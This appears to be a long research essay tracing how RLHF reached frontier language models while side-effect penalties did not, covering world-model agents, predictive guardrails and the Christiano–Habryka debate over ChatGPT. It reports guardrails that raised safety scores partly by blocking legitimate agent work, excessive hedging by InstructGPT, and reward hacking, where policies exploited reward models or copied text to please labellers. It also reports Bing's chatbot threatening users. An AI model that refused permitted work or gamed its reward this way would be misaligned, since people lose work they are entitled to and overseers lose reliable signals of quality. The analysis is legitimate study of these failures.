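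The Qwen team at Alibaba trained a world model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, web browsers, phones and other software. Their paper, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), tested it against leading general models. Another language model rated each prediction against the real response on five qualities, and the team rescaled the ratings to a 0–100 range. The new model scored 58.71 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.25. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, and no model scored above 38 at predicting web search results. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. If so, a capable language-model agent already contains some of the knowledge that a penalty would need, though a trainer may not be able to extract it reliably.

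Models can also predict what people will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict what will happen next, and in customer-service conversations the trained model predicts several replies the customer might give. A penalty that included such predictions could begin to account for effects on the reader, whom the token-by-token description leaves out.

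But errors build up over a long interaction. Long and colleagues tested this with ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent completed 93% of the tasks in the real game. In an imitation of the game run by a prompted language model, it appeared to complete 97%, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one case the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The imitation showed the object in place, and its later output stayed consistent with that mistake. A penalty based on this imitation would have measured side effects in the imitated game, whose state no longer matched the real one.

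Long and colleagues got much better results by giving the imitating model a rulebook built from 40 recorded games and a running record of the current state. The agent then completed 88% of the tasks in the imitation, and 85% succeeded on replay. In SciWorld, a game about science experiments, the same method raised success on replay from 45% to 60%, still well below the agent's 85% in the real game. Real systems can be larger than any text game, and *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the state may not fit in a prompt, in which case the model predicts without information it needs.

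### Whether better prediction is enough

Some researchers already use such predictions to stop harmful actions. In *SafePred* (2026), a language model predicts the short-term and long-term risks of each action before a computer-using agent takes it. This worked well with strong commercial models, but open-weight models without extra training had too little knowledge of actions' effects and often classified reasonable exploration as dangerous.

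Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined the approach more closely. In their strictest setting, a model predicts the consequences of each proposed action and blocks it if the forecast is bad, and the agent has to propose another. They tested four agents on digital office tasks, with a safety score for staying within the permitted tools, data and flows of information:

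| Agent | Safety score, without → with forecasts | Task completion score, without → with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

All four agents became safer on these tasks but used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share that an agent finished with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three. In separate tests on recorded behaviour, several models became much worse at spotting risks more than one step ahead. Inaction rollouts are meant to account for delayed harm, so a penalty would depend on the predictions that these models make least reliably.

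Zhao and colleagues then used the Qwen agent to test how much the content of the forecasts mattered. When they replaced the forecasts with irrelevant material, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. Regardless of their content, the forecasts may therefore have produced at least some of the improvement in the table by hindering the agent, as a badly weighted side-effect penalty does.

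In one experiment, researchers ran each proposed action in a sandbox and used the real result instead of a forecast. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts, and task completion was slightly lower. The experiment tested one agent on one benchmark, and the system checked actions against written rules while the agent worked, whereas a side-effect penalty would shape the agent during training. The result is still the most direct evidence available on whether perfectly predicting each action's immediate effects would solve the problem, and it suggests the answer is no.

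The lack of a world model is a much smaller barrier for software agents than it was in 2019, at least over a few steps and where a sandbox is available. It cannot explain why text generators were trained without side-effect penalties, because the penalties' definitions give no useful penalty there even with perfect prediction. If computation was the main obstacle for agents, penalties like AUP should start to appear in their training now. None has appeared in published work so far, but many of these tools are less than a year old, so it is too early to conclude much from that.

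## From video clips to text: what carried over and what changed

In mid-2017, Paul Christiano tried preference learning on text, with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. Their prototype used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The results did not look promising enough to scale up. People could already compare two paragraphs as well as two clips, so the obstacle can't have been the lack of a suitable input. An input that fits any domain therefore doesn't alone explain why preference learning spread.

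Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and it published its first results in September 2019. By then language models had improved a great deal. A new network design, the transformer, had replaced the LSTM, and researchers usually began with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of ordinary text before anyone trains it for a particular task.

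### Three experiments with text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the easier of their tasks, which concerned style, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. A labeller then picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 labels, slightly fewer than a single Atari game had taken, the model wrote text that people preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels brought no further improvement.

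The harder task was to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they could check copied sentences quickly. A program that only copied the first three sentences did even better than the trained model. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2.

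Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to the Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and 64,832 comparisons. They blamed the earlier trouble on the labels, so they trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. It reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between training on human feedback and training on imitation alone.

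The main fault had already appeared in the Atari experiments. As the researchers trained a model harder against a fixed reward model, people liked its summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The work also took much more compute and labor. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days and labeling took thousands of hours, whereas an Atari game in 2017 had taken roughly one day of training and five hours of labeling.

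The last step extended the method from one task to nearly any request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. Carroll Wainwright, one of the main contributors, had created SafeLife with Peter Eckersley. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers and asked for things such as stories, answers and rewrites. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four replies gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, many of them overlapping.

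People preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time. But InstructGPT often accepted false premises, and when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged too much, saying that nobody could accurately predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused the hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. They thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm.

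### The algorithm, part by part

| Component | 2017, games and robots | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, summaries | 2022, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Two clips | Four texts, picking the best | Two summaries | Four to nine replies, in order |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry, extended to four options | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry on every pair in the ranking |
| What gets a score | Each step | The whole text | The whole summary | The whole reply |
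| Policy at the start | Random weights | Pretrained | Pretrained, then trained on human examples | Pretrained, then trained on human examples |
| Reward model at the start | Random weights | Pretrained | Copy of the starting policy | Smaller model, also trained on human examples |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When people label | Throughout training | Throughout, or all beforehand | In batches | Mostly before the reinforcement learning |
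| How the system picks what to show | Disagreement within an ensemble | Random samples | Samples from several models | Samples from the current models |

The loss barely changed. Stiennon and colleagues write the chance that a person prefers the first summary as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the summaries' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the 2017 formula rearranged. The 2019 version divides exp(r) for one text by the sum of exp(r) over all four texts, so a text that scores 2.0 against three that score 1.0 has a predicted 48% chance of being the favourite. All three later formulas omit the 2017 assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time.

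Having labellers rank more than two replies saves reading time, because they can read a long prompt once and judge several replies to it. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When researchers in 2022 shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together.

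Scoring whole replies was a bigger change. In Atari, an action can affect what the agent sees minutes later, and the policy has to learn which early moves lead to reward. For InstructGPT, each episode consists of one prompt, one reply and one reward. The policy still has to learn which words led to the score, but it never has to act in a world that its words have changed. In this respect, the language version is easier than the 2017 problem.

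Labelling in batches started as a practical fix. Ziegler and colleagues had collected labels continuously, as in 2017, and retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. This seemed to help with summaries but made no difference to style. However, a bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and by the time the system had identified a careless labeller, the reward model had already trained on some of the bad labels. They recommended collecting a batch, training on it with the reward model frozen, and then collecting another batch from the improved policy, which is a much slower version of the 2017 cycle. The Atari experiments had shown that agents find loopholes in a frozen reward model, so something else had to stop the policy from exploiting them between batches.

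### The penalty for drifting

That something was a new term in the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, following earlier work on generating music and dialogue, trained the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the reward model's score. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write that reply, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β is a weight. If both models are equally likely to write a reply, the ratio π/ρ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reply loses no points. If the model in training is 100 times as likely to write it, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.46 points. The average of this logarithm over the replies that the model in training writes is called the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution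 is from another.

To show what happens without the penalty, the researchers replaced the human labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was. The policy soon produced the same gibberish after every opening, including the phrase "easily easily easily!", and the program rated it 99.97% likely to be positive, a score of about 8. If the original model would have given each of the 24 tokens a chance of one in 10,000, and the policy is almost certain to write them, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the text is about 221. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 22 points, which outweighs the score of 8.

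Besides keeping the text readable, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the original model writes. The reward model was trained only on such text, and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. The penalty also keeps the policy's output varied. In the style tasks it was part of the goal, because the labellers judged only the mood or the description and the penalty was supposed to keep the continuation on topic.

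The penalty can't determine what counts as good. During one run, a bug reversed the signs of the reward and the penalty so that the model was trained to get the lowest human ratings while still writing natural English. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

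The KL penalty also doesn't fully protect the model's existing abilities. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading and translation. Raising β, the penalty's weight, reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two of the tests. Ouyang and colleagues got better results by mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning.

The formula closely resembles a side-effect penalty, with a task reward, a weight, a baseline and a measure of deviation. It is even closer to the SafeLife penalty that compared an agent's action probabilities with those of a separate safe agent. So the method that reached frontier models did include a penalty on deviation. But this penalty compares two policies, not their effects on the world. If the original model would readily give dangerous advice, the penalty doesn't discourage the new model from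 giving it too. The drift penalty therefore isn't a version of relative reachability or AUP scaled up to frontier models, although it does show that developers were willing to subtract a penalty from the reward when it solved a problem they had.

### One method or a family resemblance

The reward-learning part of the 2017 algorithm was applied to language models almost unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as a direct application of a technique first developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano was a co-author of all four papers. Policy training changed much more, with a different starting point, a new constraint and a simpler kind of episode. The ensemble of reward models had already been dropped in 2018, before the move to text.

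The loss and the order of the steps are recognisably the same, so this can be called one method that crossed scales. It is less clear whether language models needed the Atari work. Stiennon and colleagues say their way of learning a reward came from earlier research on ranking search results. Other groups had used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue before 2019, and in that year Böhm and colleagues independently trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings. People working on text might have arrived at much the same algorithm without the experiments on games and simulated robots. If so, the method's success shows that several groups had a good idea more than it shows what a small simulated test can predict.

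### Whether pretraining did the work

The preference-learning loss was published by mid-2017, before a capable language model was available. That suggests a rival explanation, that pretraining was the breakthrough and preference learning happened to be the method available at the time.

Christiano and colleagues started from random weights, which would not work for text. An untrained Atari agent occasionally hits the ball by accident, so people have something to prefer. An untrained language model with GPT-2's vocabulary picks each token more or less at random from about 50,000, so two 24-token strings are equally meaningless, and comparing them would not teach the model English.

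Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the best policy that their penalised reward allows:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Training ideally multiplies the original probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the original model writes a good reply 1% of the time and a poor one 99% of the time, the good one scores 2 points higher, and β is 0.5, then the good reply's factor is e⁴ (about 55) times the poor one's, and its share rises to 36%. If the original model wrote the good reply only once in a million times, the same training would raise its share to about 0.005%, so preference training under this penalty mostly selects among things the pretrained model can already do.

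Once a large model was pretrained, learning from human feedback took little additional computing or data. Training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took 60, or less than 2% of that. Larger pretrained models also made better reward models. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy on summaries by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1%. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found that larger models were also better at using written feedback. In one test of revising text as instructed, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and a model of about 350 million parameters 1.0%. With only 100 samples of written feedback, the researchers then trained a model whose summaries people liked about as much as human-written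 ones.

But pretraining alone didn't produce these results. The original GPT-3 had all of the pretraining, yet people preferred the outputs of a model with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, people preferred the InstructGPT model of the same size 71% of the time. Training on human-written examples closed part of the gap, and preference training improved the results further.

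It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the comparisons themselves. InstructGPT learned from human-written replies to about 13,000 prompts and from rankings on 33,000, so the preference stage also had more human data. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford the obvious control, spending the same labelling effort on high-quality summaries for the model to imitate.

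The LSTM prototype is the closest thing to a test of the same method without a good language model. It is weak evidence, because it has no published figures and the later team also had more people and better software. But it is consistent with the other evidence, and the lack of good language models was probably the main reason for the delay between 2017 and 2019.

Pretraining explains when preference learning reached frontier training better than it explains why side-effect penalties did not. Researchers could also have trained a pretrained model with a side-effect penalty, but relative reachability and AUP have nothing useful to measure in a text. People can usefully compare texts, so preference learning could use language models once they were good enough.

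### Where human judgement runs out

Researchers have since taken the method well beyond text, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) surveys the results. Stiennon and colleagues had already suggested that their methods could apply to "any task where humans can compare samples", such as speech synthesis or music. To compare samples, a person has to be able to notice the relevant difference and judge it.

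Even in the 2017 robot tasks, people could not always see everything the reward measured. The standard versions of those tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Torques aren't visible in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty before testing their method. A robot that strained its motors could have looked just as good to the contractors as one that didn't.

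With text, the difficulty is more often that people lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The InstructGPT labellers were generally told to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in other languages. The trained model could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, even though over 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it was code. So people may not have to judge every kind of task directly, if what they teach on one kind carries over to others. The evidence for this was a handful of selected examples, and Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often it worked.

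Harm was even harder to judge. Early in the project, the researchers asked labellers whether each reply was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text. The labellers could not see who had sent a prompt or where the reply would appear. Instead, they recorded things visible in the text, such as violent content or a tone unsuitable for a customer assistant. Such a comparison is very unlikely to capture side effects that happen after someone uses the reply.

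## Commercial value as an explanation

Users can tell within minutes whether a chatbot's replies have improved, but they rarely notice an accident that a side-effect penalty has prevented. A penalty also requires extra computation, and somebody has to tune its weight. A company deciding which method to invest in would probably choose preference learning even if both worked equally well.

The resources each method needs don't by themselves explain why only preference learning reached frontier training. In SafeLife, the side-effect penalty AUP added only about a third to the training time and sometimes raised the agent's reward, while preference learning needed thousands of hours of labelling for summaries alone. If sales explain the difference, customers must be paying for what preference learning adds, and people who know the method well disagree about how much it adds.

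### Turner's list

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, recommended a grant for the work of Alex Turner, who developed AUP. Habryka wrote at the time that he thought impact measures such as AUP were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment, and that other researchers shared this view. Turner asked the forum what lay behind the pessimism. He gave himself five minutes to list reasons that he either agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise.

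One reason on the list is that competitive and social pressures push developers to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add overhead. Turner named three kinds of overhead: computation, implementation time, and longer training if the developer starts with a strict limit and relaxes it slowly.

Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took about 1.65% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. If a penalty made each run use a third more computing, as in SafeLife, and the developer tried five penalty weights, the total would be roughly 11% of the computing used for pretraining. A company that badly wanted the result could pay for that, but a competitor that skipped the penalty would save money and time. Turner also noted that if nobody knows how to align powerful AI, the first developer who allows too much impact, or drops the measure altogether, ruins things for everyone.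 In that case, the careful developer's spending would not have protected it.

Most of the list has nothing to do with money. A perfect impact measure would not tell an AI what people value. It might work only in very capable agents, or miss any effect that the agent can't predict about as well as a person could. It might also be much harder to get useful work out of a low-impact agent. Turner quoted an objection from Paul Christiano, who thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which AI keeps speeding up change in the world until people lose control of it. People would then want AI to do things with large effects, such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions, so a limit on impact would not separate good outcomes from bad ones. Christiano thought low impact would matter mainly if people had agreed not to transform the world with AI and were worried about doing so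 by accident, which he considered quite unlikely.

These objections gave safety researchers reasons to work on something else, so the penalties could have lost support even without commercial pressure.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

In early 2023, Christiano published a defence of the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Some people concerned about AI safety had argued that this work made AI more profitable and so sped up dangerous progress. Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' revenue. He wrote that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder techniques, and that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF. By imitation he meant supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict good replies that people have written or selected. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but thought that someone would have adopted it even without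 his work.

ChatGPT was about two months old by then, and Habryka used it as his main counterexample. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of that effect. He had been telling people for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models.

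ChatGPT was a commercial success. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported an estimate of 100 million users in January 2023. It also reported that Microsoft was building the technology into Office and Bing under a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and that Google was rushing out its own chatbot in response. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, put more trust in a figure of 30 million users, which came from two people with access to OpenAI's numbers. Both figures are very large for a two-month-old product, but they don't show what made people want it.

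Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to other factors. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with ordinary people, whereas the earlier models were built for software developers, and it was much easier to access. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so people discovered it all at once. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues.

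The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised a total of that size by 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about whether ChatGPT would have done as well without RLHF.

### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI's own documents contradict part of Habryka's claim. According to OpenAI (2022), ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, rather than from GPT-3. The model first learned to imitate conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. OpenAI then used ranking and reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT.

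An answer on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, quotes OpenAI's index of its models, which describes the GPT-3.5 series as trained on a mixture of text and computer code. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports what the index said about the later training of two of these models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Together, the documents give this picture:

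| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Random weights | None after pretraining |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | A GPT-3.5 model trained on text and code | Supervised, on human-written examples and the model's own best-rated replies |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | Described as an improvement on text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model |
| ChatGPT (2022) | A GPT-3.5 model | Supervised, on dialogues, then reinforcement learning with a reward model |

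ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in its pretraining, dialogue data and interface, as well as in RLHF, so Habryka's comparison can't show how much RLHF contributed.

In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast. Liam Fedus said the conversational data had turned out to have a big positive effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said ChatGPT differed little from its predecessors in raw ability on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. These remarks fit Christiano's account. But Leike also said that ChatGPT was closer to what people want from a model, which is what preference training is meant to achieve, and Heaven called RLHF the product's "secret sauce".

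### Measuring the difference

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating reinforcement learning. Christiano cited comparisons of this kind and called the gain real but modest.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports one such test. Scale sold OpenAI the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a good result. Scale asked both models to classify 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral. When the prompt included four worked examples, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, the newer model scored more than 30% higher than the older one and roughly matched the older model's score with examples.

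The second result matters more for a product because developers can put worked examples in a prompt, while chat users usually just ask for what they want. A method that helps experts little may still help the public a lot, so Christiano could be right that the gains in ability were modest and Habryka could also be right about sales.

The newer model also wrote poems that rhymed, which the older one mostly failed to do, and people preferred its explanations of its answers about 75% of the time in a sample of 100. But its outputs were about 65% longer. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with the older model's 23. OpenAI had blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who prefer longer answers that look more thorough, so some of the apparent improvement may be due to length.

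The comparison is limited in two ways. OpenAI did not say that reinforcement learning was the only change between the models. Also, text-davinci-002 learned from both human-written replies and model-written ones that labellers had scored seven out of seven. The comparison therefore leaves out what those human judgements contributed and measures only the advantage of a reward model and reinforcement learning over picking the best replies and copying them. If that advantage is small, human feedback could still be commercially vital while the 2017 algorithm was replaceable.

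Schulman's view in 2024 was close to this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that one round of training on purely human-written replies would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even very good data of that kind perfectly. An outsider would have needed several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs each time, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He said this could have come "pretty close" but would have been "non-trivial". So imitation might have produced a similar product, but only if people repeatedly edited the model's outputs.

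Later figures do not isolate the effect of preference training any better. Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 was rated about 100 Elo points above the original, which means people would prefer it about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, which covers everything done to a model after pretraining. But the causes he listed included more and better data and repeated rounds of release and collection, and he did not say how much of the gain came from preference comparisons. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, says that countless specialised models have succeeded with supervised fine-tuning alone, sometimes with as few as 1,000 to 10,000 good examples. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, and it concerns models with a narrow purpose. For general assistants in 2025 and 2026, the leading companies rarely publish scores from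 before and after each stage of training. A fair test would also have to spend the same amount of human effort on preference training and supervised fine-tuning, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to do in 2020.

### Bing and the value of avoiding bad replies

RLHF's commercial value may depend more on avoiding bad replies than on raising average quality. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF and imitation differ only modestly in producing good replies but more in avoiding bad ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about the bad ones. Habryka similarly argued that RLHF made it much easier to keep a chatbot from making controversial statements, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem had been that the underlying models were far weaker.

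Some evidence supports Habryka on this point. When it announced ChatGPT, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful outputs. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests automatically through its training on human preferences. She added that testers still found unwanted outputs, and that GPT-3.5 also produced all of them. Both statements come from the company selling the product, and neither includes a comparison with a model trained on examples of refusals.

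Habryka thought Microsoft had accidentally supplied the missing comparison. In early 2023 it added a chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot sometimes threatened or insulted users. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that it was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method after RLHF had not produced a viable product.

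Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4, but how it had trained the model remained unclear. OpenAI told Heaven only that Microsoft had customised one of its next-generation models for search and that the model incorporated advances from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5. A commentary in Communications of the ACM listed several other possible explanations. Microsoft might have found a filter too annoying to use in a search engine, switched it off to learn what could go wrong, or expected careful prompts to be enough. It might also have attached an existing RLHF system to the newer model and found that it did not work. If that last explanation were correct, Habryka's example would be evidence against his argument.

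Even if Gwern was right, Bing may only show that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself a lot, though text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even without RLHF. Habryka granted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Bing also searched the web during conversations, and some users planted pages for it to find.

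Schulman's account is further evidence that Bing's behaviour doesn't reveal how it was trained, since a powerful new model could evidently misbehave even with RLHF. He said the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 inside OpenAI still sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs", although the company had used everything it had developed for following instructions, including reinforcement learning. The model behaved more sensibly after OpenAI mixed in chat data. Schulman thought chat helped because labellers have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, while "complete this text in a helpful way" confuses both the labeller and the model.

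### Whether others would have adopted it anyway

If customer demand drove the spread of RLHF, companies with no connection to Christiano's circle should have adopted it too. Habryka noted that they were slow to do so. He said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years. He also recalled that Christiano had once argued that RLHF could not be a serious commercial bottleneck, because otherwise people who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it.

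Christiano answered that Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning who turned to language models because GPT-3 worked so well. Christiano argued that Schulman would have tried RLHF or something equally good regardless. Schulman confirmed the timing in his interview, saying that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was a poor example of someone who would have adopted the method for purely commercial reasons.

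The early work outside OpenAI on translation, dialogue and summaries supports Christiano more than either man's example does, because it made the idea available to companies that did not know about the backflipping robot. But none of it led to a product like ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of how long adoption would have taken.

On Habryka's view, RLHF was worth a great deal of money, but the industry did not recognise this until safety researchers had developed it. On Christiano's, it was worth less at first, and companies would have adopted it once it mattered to them. On either view, the prospect of revenue did not produce the early research.

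### Before there was a product

Research on learning rewards from human preferences began with plans that did not depend on having customers. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. He wanted to show that it could work so that research could move on to harder problems, such as using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Geoffrey Irving, who started the larger language team, planned to go on to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

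OpenAI had almost nothing to sell during most of this work. A leader of its product team, Applied, told The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter that the team started in the summer of 2020 to build a service around GPT-3. When he joined that October, OpenAI had about 150 employees, nearly all of them researchers, and Applied was a handful of people. The Atari experiments and the first work on GPT-2 were finished by then. Christiano wrote that the later summarisation paper advanced the method until it seemed ready for production, and that some of his colleagues then began applying it to products. That effort became InstructGPT.

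Revenue can therefore explain why companies adopted preference learning after 2020, but not why it survived until then. From 2017 to 2020 it depended on people who valued it as safety research and on organisations willing to fund it. Commercial hopes may still have played a part, since Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that an effective method of this kind would be useful apart from safety.

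Side-effect penalties had the same sort of support in those years. DeepMind employed several of the researchers, and Turner had his grant despite Habryka's doubts. The two methods fared differently only once one of them could improve something people would pay for. But by then preference learning also had a working version for text and the penalties did not, so no company could have tested a sensible penalty on its chatbot and rejected it as unprofitable. Lack of demand and lack of a suitable definition would each explain why the penalties weren't used in chatbots, and the history isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

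Agents that act on a customer's computer are a better test of this explanation than chatbots. Customers notice when an agent deletes a file, so companies have an obvious reason to prevent such side effects. If side-effect penalties are still missing from the training of these agents, lack of demand is a much weaker explanation than it was for chatbots.

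## What remains of the method in frontier training, and where it fails

Companies still collect human comparisons to train their leading models, but they do not disclose how much of the training depends on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the techniques used after pretraining. It also states that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", which is essentially what the Atari contractors did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, no longer names RLHF in its description of training but keeps the sentence about crowd workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for text and images used during reinforcement learning. Such data can come from people or from other models, and Anthropic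 does not give the proportions.

OpenAI says it trained its 2026 model GPT-5.5 with data from users and human trainers, and with reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason. It had described its process more fully a year earlier, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trained GPT-4o on good replies written by people or by existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for its models, and whether users liked them. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal.

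Developers still use human comparisons in 2026. It is harder to tell whether they still use a Bradley-Terry reward model to turn those comparisons into scores, because they now have several alternatives.

### Training without a reward model

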